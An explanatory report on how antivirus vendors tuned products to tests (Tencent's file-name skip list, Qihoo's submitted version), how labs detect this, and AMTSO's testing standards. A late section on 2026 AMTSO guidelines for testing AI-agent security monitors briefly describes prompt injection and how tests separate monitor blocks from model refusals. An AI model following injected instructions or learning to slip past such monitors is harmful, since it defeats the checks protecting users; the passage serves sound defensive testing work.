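Andreas Marx, AV-Test's chief executive, explained in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* that the product had a list of file names to ignore, such as AcroRd32.exe (Adobe's Acrobat Reader). The list included both well-known and less common programs, and each month it grew by exactly the programs that AV-Test used in its next test.

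In The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015), John Hawes of Virus Bulletin said that the list seemed to change whenever the testers changed their programs. He suggested that Tencent could have kept up by using data that he said its software sent back from every user. Data from a copy running in a laboratory could have shown Tencent which programs the testers were using.

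The shortcut also created a security risk, which AV-Test warned about in its first notice on the case. Because the product checked only a program's name, Tencent's engine would not have scanned a malicious program called AcroRd32.exe. The Register pointed out that malware writers could use the listed names to hide their programs. Neither AV-Test nor The Register cited an actual attack.

AV-Test had become suspicious when Tencent's performance improved sharply from one month to the next, and Qihoo's accusations had also drawn attention to the company. When the laboratory renamed its test programs and ran the test again, Tencent's performance fell significantly. This is strong evidence of tuning to the test because the programs did the same work under their new names. In effect, the comparison measured a score gap for speed, with the original names as exposed test items and the new names as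 fresh ones.

Tencent called the accusation groundless and threatened to sue AV-Test. In *Tencent to sue testing lab over cheating claims* (He Yini, 2015), Wu Bo, a deputy general manager at Tencent, said the company had submitted the same product it gave to users. The laboratories agreed that the shortcuts were in all recent public versions. Wu also argued that a remarkable gain in performance justified a minimal loss of security.

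Tencent's list followed AV-Test's selection of programs, including less common ones, rather than the programs its customers used most. Most customers would therefore have gained little speed in return for the extra risk, which makes Wu's argument less convincing. Virus Bulletin made the same assessment in a statement reproduced in Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (2015).

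A reader of that post, drsolly, who had worked on antivirus software 25 years earlier, blamed the test, arguing that AV-Test could have given its programs random names each month. This would have taken seconds and made Tencent's list useless. Another reader replied that vendors had agreed to the test rules and that Tencent had tried to get round them. Tencent was responsible for the shortcut, but using programs with predictable names in a speed test makes such a shortcut easy.

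Drsolly also pointed out that skipping files can be legitimate. A product can scan a file once, record a checksum (a number calculated from the file's contents) and skip later full scans as long as the checksum stays the same. Renaming a file does not change its checksum, so giving the files random names would not have penalised a product that saved time this way.

On 5 May the laboratories announced that they would revoke all the affected awards from 2015 and impose stricter controls on vendors. Wu said AV-Comparatives had assured Tencent that it would not cancel any awards, since the problem did not affect its tests. Both statements could be true if none of AV-Comparatives' awards depended on the shortcut, but The Register reported that Tencent would lose all its awards from that year.

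The laboratories had found no significant benefit from the flags in Baidu's product, but The Register reported on 6 May that researchers were still looking into the accusations against the company.

### Predicted tests and copied verdicts

Microsoft described a form of tuning that did not break any test's rules. In 2013 Holly Stewart, a manager at its Malware Protection Center, told the British magazine PC Pro that part of the team had once worked on predicting what tests would contain, and that Microsoft had since moved that work to threats affecting its customers.

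Predicting a test can improve real protection if the tester has chosen threats that customers are likely to encounter. But analysts may spend time on files that matter only to the tester before addressing more common threats. Microsoft's products were doing poorly in independent tests at the time, which gave the company a reason to play down the value of a good score. Even so, it admitted to a practice that outsiders could not easily have discovered, because a detection added for a predicted test looks the same as any other.

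Copying can be equally hard to recognise. In its 2010 experiment, Kaspersky could trace the spread of its false verdicts only because it had made the files itself and knew they were harmless. When several products flag a malicious file, their agreement does not show whether they copied one another or analysed it separately.

In a cruder case, critics in 2013 accused Armor for Android of being little more than a scanner built on VirusTotal with fake malware warnings added, according to The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine*. Technology sites had praised the app for its low impact on performance and battery life. By 2015 it appeared to have become a legitimate product.

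### Which routes to overfitting did the vendors take?

The main cases fit the four routes to overfitting roughly as follows:

| Case | Closest route | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Solomon's, 1997 | Recognising the test | A competitor's press release |
| Kaspersky's experiment, 2010 | Copying verdicts | A competitor's experiment |
| Microsoft, before 2013 | Memorising predicted examples | Microsoft's own account |
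| Qihoo, 2015 | Choosing a version by its score | An article on a competitor's platform, then an investigation |
| Tencent, 2015 | Memorising test items | A sudden improvement, then a test with new file names |

Some of these labels involve a judgement about the vendor's purpose. Dr Solomon's scanner responded to a high number of infections, which is typical of a test but could also occur on a badly infected computer. Qihoo's case fits least well, because the company submitted one configuration for testing and gave most customers another, rather than fitting one product to a set of examples. The flags in the three Chinese products could have been used to recognise a test, but the laboratories did not show that Baidu or Tencent had gained from them.

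New test examples would have exposed only some of these practices. They exposed Tencent, because its list contained particular names. They would not have exposed Qihoo, because Bitdefender's engine could also catch malware new to the test. In Dr Solomon's case, a large collection with many new viruses could have made the score even more misleading, because heuristics help most with viruses the vendor has not analysed. A reviewer could have avoided the problem by scanning the viruses one at a time.

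Few cases of tuning have been proven. Of the cases in the table, only Qihoo's and Tencent's led the laboratories to revoke awards. Tuning may have been more common than this, because outsiders mostly found out when a competitor had a reason to investigate or a vendor left an obvious trace. Cluley's *Revealed* reproduces a notice in which AV-Test said it had started checking its performance tests for manipulation after examining its protection tests in the Qihoo case. It had already found strong evidence against a second vendor, soon identified as Tencent. Finding a second case so quickly suggests that others may have gone unnoticed, but it doesn't show how many vendors were tuning their products.

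## How far did detection fall on malware the vendors had not yet seen?

Products that caught every virus on the WildList often missed half of the malware that appeared in the days after their last update. Testers measured this with frozen-product tests, in which they stopped a product's updates on a fixed date and then had it scan malware that appeared later. A vendor cannot write signatures for files it has never received, so these tests measure how well a product recognises malware by its general features. Customers' products keep receiving updates, so a low score doesn't mean that customers were equally exposed. It also doesn't mean that the vendor had tuned its product to other tests.

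### How a frozen-product test works

The tester installs the product, updates it, and then freezes it by blocking further updates. Over the following days, the tester collects malware that nobody seems to have reported before the freeze, checks that the files are malicious, and scans them with the frozen product. The tester also scans malware from before the freeze for comparison. If the product catches 95 percent of the older files and 60 percent of the newer ones, its detection rate has fallen by 35 percentage points.

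AV-Comparatives called its version a retrospective test. For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010), it stopped updating 20 products on 10 February 2010 and used them to scan 27,271 malicious files that appeared between 11 and 18 February. TrustPort and Panda caught the most, at 63 percent each, and Kingsoft caught the fewest, at 11 percent. Nine products caught 43 percent or less.

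Products with the same detection rate could differ widely in false alarms. K7 and eScan each caught 50 percent of the new files, but in February K7 had raised 193 false alarms on clean files and eScan only one. Avira's scanner had the highest detection rate in both of the laboratory's 2009 retrospective tests but missed the top award both times because it raised too many false alarms, according to Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* and *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (both 2009).

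Testers can't easily be sure that a file is new to every vendor. AV-Comparatives tried to use only malware that had not appeared before the freeze, and checked this against records that vendors shared. It found that some vendors had seen certain files months or even years before others. If such a file gets into the test, it is an exposed seed for one vendor and a fresh seed for another.

Virus Bulletin began a similar test in February 2009, called RAP, for "reactive and proactive". *VB RAP testing* (Hawes, 2009) explained that the magazine had always closed its sample collections a few days before vendors submitted their products, so that every vendor had time to cover the samples. RAP added a set of malware from the week after submission and compared detection of that set with detection of sets from each of the three weeks before. Laboratories exchanged most of these samples daily, so a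 well-connected vendor would have received the earlier sets at about the same time as the magazine.

Hawes expected detection to decline slightly as the samples got newer and then to drop more sharply after the submission date. Trial runs broadly followed this pattern, but many products did worse on the three-week-old samples than on the one-week-old ones. Hawes advised readers to wait for several rounds before drawing conclusions about any product.

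### Virus Bulletin's results from June 2017

By 2017 the RAP test compared the ten days before the freeze with the ten days after it, each divided into two five-day sets. Virus Bulletin's editor, Grooten (2017), in *VB100 Comparative Review*, published results for 30 products on Windows 7 and Windows 10. The table shows the Windows 7 scores of one product, Bitdefender's GravityZone, next to those of the whole group:

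| Samples | Bitdefender GravityZone | Average of 30 products | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildList | 100% | 99.99% | 99.77% to 100% |
| 6 to 10 days before the freeze | 92.7% | 88% | 36% to 98% |
| 1 to 5 days before | 92.3% | 86% | 47% to 97% |
| 1 to 5 days after | 73.6% | 65% | 20% to 82% |
| 6 to 10 days after | 51.5% | 48% | 16% to 67% |

All 30 products did worse after the freeze than before it, on both versions of Windows. They also did worse in the second five days after the freeze than in the first, except for AVG on Windows 7, whose detection rate rose from 60.7 to 62.8 percent. Virus Bulletin's online results table shows zeros for three more products, from ESET, Kaspersky and Tencent, because they did not take part in the RAP test.

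Many of the products shared an engine, so the 30 results are not independent. Nine products, including Bitdefender's, scored between 51.4 and 51.9 percent on the newest samples. But detection also fell for products with quite different engines, so the decline was not limited to Bitdefender's engine.

The WildList scores barely reflected these differences. Panda's free product and Avast both caught everything on the list, but Avast caught 66 percent of the newest samples and Panda caught 22 percent.

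### What caused the drop?

Under Virus Bulletin's published rules, products scanned the older samples with full internet access and the newer ones with none. During the freeze they lost both updates and cloud lookups, which check unrecognised files against the vendor's servers. Newer malware and the loss of these services would have lowered detection even if a vendor had never tried to do well in a test.

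Bitdefender's scores partly separate the effect of losing the cloud from the effect of newer malware. Its detection fell by about 19 points between the last five days before the freeze and the first five days after it, when it lost both updates and cloud lookups. It fell by another 22 points over the next five days. The product was offline for both of the later sets, so the loss of the cloud cannot easily explain the second fall. More likely, the newer files had less in common with malware the product already recognised, which is ageing rather than overfitting.

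Losing access to the cloud can sharply reduce detection. In its March 2026 test, AV-Comparatives scanned the same 10,000 malicious files with and without an internet connection. The average detection rate was 96.8 percent online and 91.2 percent offline. Panda's rate fell from 88.2 to 56.1 percent, while Bitdefender's was 97.6 percent either way. If Bitdefender's scanner depended as little on the cloud in 2017, missing updates and newer malware account for nearly all of its decline in the RAP test.

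The scores from before the freeze are better evidence that some products were fitted to the WildList. VirIT eXplorer PRO caught everything on the list but only 41 percent of the malware from the previous ten days, even though it had its updates and an internet connection. Panda's free product caught 67 percent of that malware. Missing updates cannot explain these gaps. But some of the RAP samples were fairly uncommon, so a small vendor that dealt with the most common threats first could have produced the same result without considering the test.

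AV-Comparatives warned readers of its 2010 report not to be alarmed by low percentages, because a product kept up to date will detect more. Grooten's figures support this. In the RAP test, products with updates and internet access caught on average at least 80 percent of even the newest malware, compared with 45 percent of samples from the tenth day after the freeze. Most customers used their products in conditions closer to those behind the 80 percent figure.

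Updates do not remove the problem entirely. AV-Comparatives acknowledged in the same report that there is always a period before an update arrives when only general detection methods can protect the user. Someone who receives a malicious file during that period is in much the same position as someone using a frozen product.

Both laboratories also scanned the files without running them, so products could not stop malware by its behaviour, as they could on customers' computers. Grooten gave the example of WannaCry, malware that spread around the world in May 2017. Few signatures detected it on the first day, but many products stopped it when it ran. A test that only scans files with a frozen product therefore underestimates customers' protection against new malware.

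### New viruses made for a test

A tester can also obtain unfamiliar malware by making it. In 2006 the American magazine Consumer Reports tested 12 antivirus products on 5,500 new variants of known viruses, which the consultancy Independent Security Evaluators helped create. According to Dunn (2006), the magazine said it wanted threats that were not on any signature list and had derived them from six categories of virus that users were likely to encounter.

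Evon Beckford of Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, told Datamation that products would not need to predict new viruses if vendors could update signatures instantly, but that vendors could not always do so. It was reasonable to test how well products predicted new viruses, and the method had an advantage over freezing because no vendor could have seen the files. A tester could therefore leave a product's updates and cloud lookups on and still measure its response to something new.

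The antivirus industry objected strongly to a test company creating malware. John Hawes said in Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006) that the industry had always opposed creating malware for any purpose, and that it was unnecessary because other people were writing plenty of new viruses. The columnist Seltzer wrote in *Ethics and Virus Testing* (2006) that many reviewers had considered making their own viruses but had not done it.

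Others disputed the method's accuracy. On a security mailing list, one participant argued that new viruses were probably the best test of a scanner meant to detect them. The antivirus veteran Drsolly (2006) replied that they were one of the worst tests, about as good as throwing dice. Harley (2006) wrote a sarcastic letter to the research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who had called the test fair and rigorous. But Harley admitted in the letter that scanners were much better at finding known viruses than unknown ones, which was the weakness Consumer Reports had set out to measure.

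The ethical objection became harder to answer once RAP had shown that testers could get new malware by waiting a week. The test may also have been inaccurate, because real criminals choose changes that help a virus spread or avoid detection, and a consultant's changes may be different. The number of variants makes the test look more precise than it was. All 5,500 came from six categories, so a single detection rule could have decided hundreds of results.

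Professional tests have since included altered samples. An AV-Comparatives test, quoted in the MalwareTips forum discussion *AV-Comparatives APT Detection Coverage Test 2026*, covered malware used by state-linked hacking groups, including modified versions of known files. AV-Comparatives suggested that products might be less effective against modified malware from recent campaigns because vendors had fewer public examples to learn from.

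### Weighting misses by how many users meet them

All the tests described so far count each missed file equally, whether it was found on a million computers or on one. AV-Comparatives' *Supplementary Report to the File Detection Test of September 2015* (2015) instead rescored 21 products by how many users had encountered the malware they missed. Microsoft, which had said in 2013 that it was concentrating on threats to its customers instead of on predicted tests, paid for the report.

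The calculation gave each family of related malware a weight based on the number of computers that had encountered it, then divided that weight among the family's files on the same basis. A product's score was 100 percent minus the combined weight of the files it missed.

Suppose a family has 91 files in the test. Ten computers encountered one of the files, and one computer encountered each of the other 90. That makes 100 encounters, so the first file gets 10 percent of the family's weight. If the family makes up 0.05 percent of the whole test, missing that file lowers the score by 0.005 percentage points, and missing any of the others lowers it by 0.0005. An ordinary test would deduct the same amount for each miss.

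The new weights changed the order of the products considerably:

| Product | Ordinary detection rate | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 91.4% | 99.0% |
| Trend Micro | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Bitdefender | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Avast | 99.2% | 95.9% |
| AVG | 93.4% | 89.3% |

Microsoft missed 8.6 percent of the 166,522 files, but it rose from last place to sixth because few users had encountered the ones it missed. Avast missed only 0.8 percent, but those files were much more common.

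Microsoft had a stake in this result and supplied all the data on encounters, which came from more than 200 million computers running its own security software. That software was less likely to report a file it did not recognise, so files that Microsoft missed could have seemed rarer than they were. The method reduced this problem by including early warnings based on suspicious behaviour and by giving an average weight to malware families with no recorded encounters. AV-Comparatives called the report a prototype and said that its ordinary test sets had to remain independent of any single vendor's data.

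Weighting by prevalence helps an ordinary user judge how much harm a product's misses are likely to cause. It is less useful to an organisation worried about a targeted attack, since malware written for one company would barely affect the score. It also doesn't correct for vendors having already seen the test files, because a vendor can prepare for a common file as easily as for a rare one.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

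In AV-Comparatives' current tests, products keep their updates and cloud lookups, and protection rates are close to 100 percent. In the September 2025 test, 19 products each stopped between 99.48 and 100 percent of 9,995 malicious files, and four stopped every file. The range in March 2026 was only slightly wider.

A new rule for 2026 makes the test set slightly harder. The testers start with just over 10,000 files and remove the oldest of those that every product detected until 10,000 remain. Removing files that no product missed makes each miss count for slightly more, but it cannot change the order of the products.

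The protection rate still separates the weakest products from the rest. In March 2026, 14 of the 20 products missed between two and nine files, while the other six missed between 41 and 91. Trend Micro and Quick Heal were among the three weakest in both tests. Trend Micro missed 48 files in September and 91 in March, and Quick Heal missed 52 and 50.

The differences among the best 14 products mean very little. They missed an average of about five files each, and the range of two to nine is roughly what chance would produce if all 14 were equally good. AV-Comparatives put them all in the same group for its awards. Some were also nearly the same product, since AVG and Norton use Avast's engine and all three had identical results.

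The products differed more in false alarms, which ranged from 3 for Kaspersky to 85 for Panda in September 2025. McAfee stopped every malicious file but raised 46 false alarms, and received the lowest of the four award levels. These counts can change a lot between tests. Microsoft's fell from 27 to 3 by March, and McAfee's from 46 to 14, so a buyer would do better to look at more than one round.

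AV-Comparatives also runs a test that takes malware from live web addresses, which gives vendors less time to prepare. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) had 200 test cases, so each miss lowered a product's score by half a percentage point, more than the entire gap between the best 14 products in the larger test. The laboratory combines several months of results before it gives awards, and seven of 20 products received the highest award for February to May, according to AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results* (2026).

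## What did AMTSO change in antivirus testing, and what did it leave open?

AMTSO, the standards body that vendors and testers founded in 2008, changed how the two sides deal with each other more than it changed the samples in tests. Testers who follow its rules publish a plan for each test and let vendors check how their products are set up. Vendors who accept the rules in full must disclose any product features that respond to testing. But the rules do not require testers to use samples that vendors have never seen, and some of the rules make it easier for vendors to prepare for tests.

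### How AMTSO began

Vendors and testers met in Reykjavik in May 2007 for a workshop on antivirus testing and continued the discussion in Seoul that December. In January 2008, more than 40 technologists and testers met in Bilbao to agree on a charter, at a meeting hosted by the vendor Panda Security. AMTSO's *Security Software Industry Takes First Steps Towards Forming Anti-malware Testing Standards Organization* (2008), published on 4 February, listed 25 organisations that had attended. Most were vendors, but the testers AV-Comparatives and AV-Test were also there. Virus Bulletin had other commitments but supported the plan, according to its *New security software testing standards body formed* (2008).

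AMTSO's founders said they started it because the way testers evaluated products increasingly failed to match what the products did. A Kaspersky researcher who took part in the early talks wrote in Securelist's *Founding of AMTSO* that security software had changed enormously in ten years while most tests had not kept up. The researcher expected that better tests might lower scores, but thought this would not be a bad thing if the scores reflected what products could really do. Vendors also had a commercial reason to want new tests, because a product that stopped malware as it ran got no credit for this when testers only scanned stored files.

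AMTSO's founding announcement did not mention vendors tuning products to tests. Myles Jordan had raised the problem in Reykjavik, in a remark about the WildList, but it was one concern among several.

### Principles, guidance and shared samples

AMTSO's first two documents were a list of basic principles and a guide to dynamic testing, in which the tester runs malware on a live computer. eWeek's *Anti-Malware Testing Guidelines Important First Step* reported that the principles required testers to check that their samples were malicious and to be open about their methods. The principles also required a test's method to suit its purpose, which would limit the WildList to checking a minimum standard.

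When testers check their samples, products no longer gain from copying another vendor's mistaken verdict on a harmless file, which is one kind of overfitting. But checking takes time, and vendors may receive the same files before the tester finishes. Openness creates a similar problem, because testers who disclose where their samples came from also tell vendors where to look.

AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016) recommends running malware because this is closer to what happens on a victim's computer. The main benefit is that a product can also pass by recognising harmful behaviour, so its vendor has less need to prepare a signature for every test file. However, running the malware does not make it any newer, and a product with a signature for the file can still stop it. Harley (2010), in *AMTSOlutely fabulous*, wrote that the cost and technical difficulty of dynamic tests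 deterred even testers who knew they should switch to them.

In 2009, AMTSO published a paper on validating samples and another on the issues involved in creating them. In 2012 it published one on selecting samples, according to AMTSO's *Documents*. The antivirus industry had long opposed making malware for tests, as Consumer Reports found in 2006. That opposition makes overfitting easier, because it rules out the one kind of malware that no vendor can have received before the test.

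By 2010 AMTSO also had a Review Analysis Board, which had begun to check published tests against AMTSO's principles. Such a review can show that a test set was stale or badly checked, but only after buyers have seen the scores. AMTSO did not certify tests or testers at that time. Harley, who worked for the vendor ESET, noted that some people wanted AMTSO to police the industry, but he thought it would do better to build agreement first.

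The ThreatList, which replaced the WildList, is based on AMTSO's shared sample system, the Real Time Threat List (RTTL). The RTTL's 24-hour delay before wider access makes overfitting harder for most vendors, but the biggest contributors have an advantage in any test drawn from the list because they have already seen their own samples. A tester could correct for this by excluding each vendor's own samples from that vendor's score. AMTSO (2026) reported in a newsletter that, as of September 2026, the working group that runs the list was planning changes to its structure and content.

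### What the Testing Protocol Standard requires

AMTSO's members approved draft testing standards in May 2017. *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* (Jacob, 2017) said this followed several recent controversies over published tests. The first full version came a year later. Version 1.2, AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), let testers choose their own methods and regulated what testers and vendors had to tell each other. It warned that following the rules did not guarantee accurate results.

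Testers had moved to version 1.3 of the Standard by the end of that year (Lajsz, 2019, *MRG Effitas Test Plan for Q1 2020 360 Degree Assessment and Certification*). They were still using that version in August 2026, even though AMTSO had designed the Standard to be reviewed every six months.

Version 1.2 required testers to notify vendors between two months and five business days before a test began. The test plan had to describe the kinds of threat, the product versions and settings, the scoring, and how the tester would collect and check samples. It also had to give a start date or a range of dates of up to three months. AMTSO wanted testers to explain why their samples were relevant without giving vendors enough information to influence the results.

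Advance notice makes overfitting somewhat easier. A vendor that knows the kind of threat and the date can assign analysts to that threat before the test, much as Microsoft's team once did for tests it had predicted. But the plan does not include the samples, so the vendor cannot write signatures for them unless it can work out which files the tester will use. The notice also gives vendors a chance to spot mistakes in how the tester has configured their products, which would make the scores wrong. In an example from version 1.2, a tester who saw a product's detection fall from 90 percent to zero in a month had to try to contact the vendor before calling the product defective.

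AMTSO's rule on early access to samples was meant to treat vendors equally. Version 1.2 called it unfair to show the samples to some vendors before a test and not to others. It did not forbid showing them to every vendor, even though all of them could then tune their products to the samples.

Testers were also supposed to disclose when they had used a commercial or industry feed that only some vendors received. If a tester knew that a vendor had already seen some of the samples, AMTSO considered this relevant to the test's fairness. Disclosure can warn readers to discount a score, but it doesn't prevent vendors from seeing samples before the test. Readers could estimate how much to discount the score if the tester also published the share of samples each vendor had seen.

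Two of the rules address the kind of conduct that laboratories uncovered at Qihoo and Tencent in 2015. Vendors who took "Participant" status had to tell the tester about any significant difference between the tested product and the one customers got (AMTSO called a specially prepared product a "golden sample"). They also had to disclose features that treated files differently because of names or folders that testers were known to use. In return, they could inspect their product's configuration and publish comments on the test.

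These disclosures make overfitting harder, but few vendors agree to make them. In AV-Test's 2026 tests of business products, two vendors took Participant status and 12 did not, according to AMTSO's *AV-Test Windows Business Test Series 2026* (2026). In the consumer tests, four did and 12 did not, according to AMTSO's *AV-Test Windows Consumer Test Series 2026* (2026). A vendor may decline for harmless reasons, such as the paperwork, but a vendor with something to hide can also decline, and the tester can still test its product. Version 1.2 also let Participants mark some disclosures as confidential, so readers of the results might never learn about them.

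Version 1.2 banned every tested vendor, Participant or not, from changing a product during a test specifically to affect the results. Examples of banned changes included adding features that appear only in tests and tuning features to a known test environment. Vendors could still make ordinary improvements, such as adding new signatures. The ban was hard to enforce because outsiders could not tell which signatures a vendor had written for a test. It also applied only to changes made while the vendor knew a test was under way, so a vendor could prepare during the notice period without breaking this rule.

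### Why vendors check the missed samples afterwards

If vendors checked samples before a test, they could add detection for all of them to their products, as they did with the WildList. If they check the samples after the test, the tester has already recorded which ones each product missed. A vendor can still use the files to correct the tester's mistakes and improve its product, but it can't remove a real miss from the results.

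The schedule that Virus Bulletin set for its VB100 tests in 2026 keeps to this order:

| Stage | Timing |
|---|---|
| Virus Bulletin notifies vendors, who can send new versions and check the configuration | At least 10 days before the test |
| Testing begins | First working day of the month |
| Virus Bulletin checks the samples and discards unsuitable ones | 5 to 6 working days later |
| Vendors receive preliminary results | 2 to 4 working days later |
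| Vendors can dispute the results | At least one week |
| Virus Bulletin publishes the final report | 1 to 3 working days later |

Because Virus Bulletin checks the samples after the test, it can also use newer files, since the check no longer delays the start.

Correcting a test set can change which product scores higher. Suppose a set of 1,000 supposedly malicious files includes 20 harmless ones. One product catches 950 of the 980 malicious files and ignores the harmless ones, so it scores 95 percent. Another catches only 940 but also flags the 20 harmless files, perhaps because its vendor copied another scanner's verdicts, so it scores 96 percent. Once the tester removes the harmless files, the first product scores 96.9 percent and the second 95.9 percent.

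Disputes alone would not find all such errors, because a vendor has reason to challenge a file its product missed but not a harmless file that earned it a point. The tester's own checks therefore matter even when vendors review the results. Vendors could also have unequal access to disputes, because version 1.2 allowed testers to offer them only to Participants or to clients who paid for consultancy. The tester had to state this policy in the test plan and tell readers if only some vendors had taken part.

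Feedback after a test shows vendors samples that could be reused in the next one. Version 1.2 advised testers to choose samples they could share with vendors, or at least to give vendors enough evidence to check a miss and fix it, but it set no limit on reusing samples. In July 2025, AMTSO (2025) planned to discuss proposals for more detailed and timely feedback. Customers benefit when vendors fix problems sooner, but the more detail a tester provides, the more important it is to replace the samples before the next test.

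### The NSS Labs lawsuit

NSS Labs, a Texas testing company, thought the Standard gave vendors too much information. Its quarrel with vendors had begun earlier, when it rated CrowdStrike's Falcon product "caution". CrowdStrike said the testing was faulty and incomplete and asked a court to stop the report. The judge refused, and NSS Labs published it during a security conference in 2017, TechTarget reported. The two companies later settled, and NSS Labs withdrew the results, admitted they were incomplete and apologised, according to TechTarget. The case shows why vendors want to check a test before its results come out.

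In September 2018 NSS Labs sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under US antitrust law. It alleged that vendors had agreed to boycott any tester who did not follow the Standard. According to its complaint, Symantec's Mark Kennedy emailed AMTSO's members three days before they adopted the Standard, saying that Symantec would use it for all the tests it commissioned privately and would not deal with testing companies that did not follow it. Kennedy also belonged to the group that wrote the Standard.

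NSS Labs argued that advance test plans let vendors tailor their products to the threats in a test, giving consumers a false impression of how secure the products were. Notice does help a vendor prepare, but NSS Labs went too far in suggesting that vendors learned exactly what they would face. A vendor told to expect "ransomware in March" still has a great many possible files to cover, and preparing for all of them would help customers too.

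In *AMTSO rejects baseless allegations*, Batchelder replied as AMTSO's president that the Standard did not tolerate "fitted" results or undisclosed advantages for vendors who paid more. The Standard did allow testers to sell extra services, including disputes, as long as they disclosed it.

The judge dismissed the claims in August 2019 but allowed NSS Labs to amend them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2019) emphasised that the Standard was voluntary and that NSS Labs was still testing products without giving notice. It found no facts to suggest that AMTSO or ESET had joined a conspiracy. ESET had voted against the Standard, although NSS Labs' lawyer said this was because ESET wanted a stricter one. The judge did not have to decide whether advance notice made cheating easier.

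NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in September, according to MLex's *NSS Labs files amended lawsuit against Symantec, others* (2019), but dropped the case on 3 December. NSS Labs (2019) said it did so because AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced and vendors were working better with testers. Symantec's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2019), noted that NSS Labs withdrew the day before its reply to new motions to dismiss was due. Both accounts may be true, but the timing suggests that NSS Labs also doubted its chances in court. Law360 reported that AMTSO then demanded its legal fees, arguing that the case should never have been filed.

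### Do vendors control the rules?

The lawsuit also drew attention to AMTSO's membership. AMTSO had claimed a legal protection that covers standards bodies only if they balance the interests of those involved. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the US Department of Justice urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified, because AMTSO had admitted that vendors outnumbered testers. The department added that even a 70 percent voting threshold would not protect a minority if one group held most of the votes.

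AMTSO answered that anyone could join, though it had three times as many vendors as testers, according to National Law Review. Open membership does not solve the problem, because a body open to an industry with more vendors than test laboratories will tend to have more vendors too. Vendor representatives also made up most of the group that worked on version 1.2, with ten of the 15 places, while two members represented the test laboratories AV-Comparatives and SE Labs. Former members of the group included staff from NSS Labs.

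Harley had defended AMTSO against this charge in 2010, writing that vendors knew the technology best and that most of them believed they would gain from better tests. AMTSO also had an advisory board of people who knew the industry but had no stake in promoting it, to keep AMTSO from becoming a clique of self-interested vendors. The board's advice could embarrass the vendors but would not change how many votes they held.

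Each vendor gains from rules that stop its competitors from cheating, so it is unsurprising that a body full of vendors requires the disclosure of golden samples. But all vendors also gain from early notice and detailed feedback on their misses. A vendor majority is therefore most likely to shape the rules in its own favor on notice and feedback, the two practices that do most to expose test samples.

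More recent figures look more balanced. Members filled four board seats in June 2025, two with people from test laboratories and two from vendors, according to an AMTSO press release (2025). Six of the 14 contributors to AMTSO's 2026 guidelines on AI agents worked for testers.

### AMTSO's rules for testing protection of AI agents

AMTSO's work now includes monitors and other products that protect AI agents. Its AI working group released draft guidelines in June 2026 and invited comments from members and non-members until 20 July. AMTSO adopted the final version on 2 September. Laboratories had already begun testing AI security products under the older Standard. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) records that SecureIQLab gave notice of one such test in March and published it in July.

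The June draft, AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), warns testers about overfitting. It advises them not to build a test set around a single vendor's design, AI model or agent program, or to rely on one type of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an agent reads. This advice is meant to keep the test from favouring one kind of product. A varied test set also makes it harder for a vendor to pass by learning a few patterns, but it can still consist of known attacks.

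The draft also tells testers to distinguish attacks the security product blocks from those the AI model refuses by itself. Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks, the model refuses 40, and the product blocks 45 of the other 60. Counting the refusals as successes would give the product a score of 85 percent, though it stopped only 75 percent of the attacks that got past the model. To avoid this, the draft asks testers to confirm that each attack works with the product switched off, preferably both before and after the test, because a model update could change the result. It also asks them to repeat runs when an agent's behaviour varies and to report the spread of outcomes.

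Testers may use published attacks, attacks supplied by researchers or vendors, and attacks they create themselves, as long as they record the origin of each. They should also avoid relying too heavily on any one vendor. Accepting attacks that testers create departs from the industry's old position on malware. Creating these attacks is also less risky than creating malware, because a tester can run them in a closed environment with fake passwords and a fake destination for stolen data. Such an attack can be a fresh seed, at least until the tester shares it.

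The draft doesn't say how long testers should keep their attacks secret or when they should replace them. It asks testers to save the full prompts and records of each run so that vendors can review and dispute the results. Those records could easily become training data for a monitor built on a language model. The working group also left open whether AMTSO should publish standard sets of attacks, which would bring back the WildList's trade-off between making results comparable and keeping samples secret.

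## Were spam filters tuned to their tests as well?

Spam filters show much less evidence of tuning than antivirus products do. Researchers who compared filters on public and private mail from 2005 to 2007 found that they did not do much better on the public mail, and there seems to be no documented case of a vendor cheating in a spam test as Qihoo and Tencent did in antivirus tests. Spammers have done more to undermine the tests, by adapting their messages to known filters and removing testers' addresses from their mailing lists.

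### Why spam filters are hard to test

A spam test needs real legitimate mail as well as real spam, but few people will publish their mail, and those who would can't give permission for everyone who wrote to them. Lynam's doctoral thesis, *Spam Filter Improvement Through Measurement* (University of Waterloo, 2009), described the only public collection of nearly unedited mail that researchers had before 2005. The collection was small, combined several people's mail with newsgroup messages, and lacked much of the technical information in the headers. It also didn't reliably show the order in which messages arrived, and changing that order could greatly alter a filter's score.

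The order of the messages matters because many filters learn from their users. When someone marks a missed message as spam, the filter changes how it classifies later ones. Two people who install the same product will soon have different filters, and a test that leaves out these corrections measures a filter that neither of them uses.

Spam also changes quickly, so a collection that takes a year to assemble will miss the latest campaigns. Adam O'Donnell claimed that stored spam becomes misleading within hours, though that may be an exaggeration.

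Finally, testers need to know which messages are spam, and users mislabel some of them. One volunteer, known as Mr. X, had reported his filter's errors as he noticed them over eight months. Researchers then ran several filters on his 49,086 messages, re-examined every disagreement, and found 421 spam messages recorded as legitimate. A filter that correctly caught those messages would have appeared to raise 421 false alarms, more than ten times the true number for the best filters.

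### The TREC Spam Track

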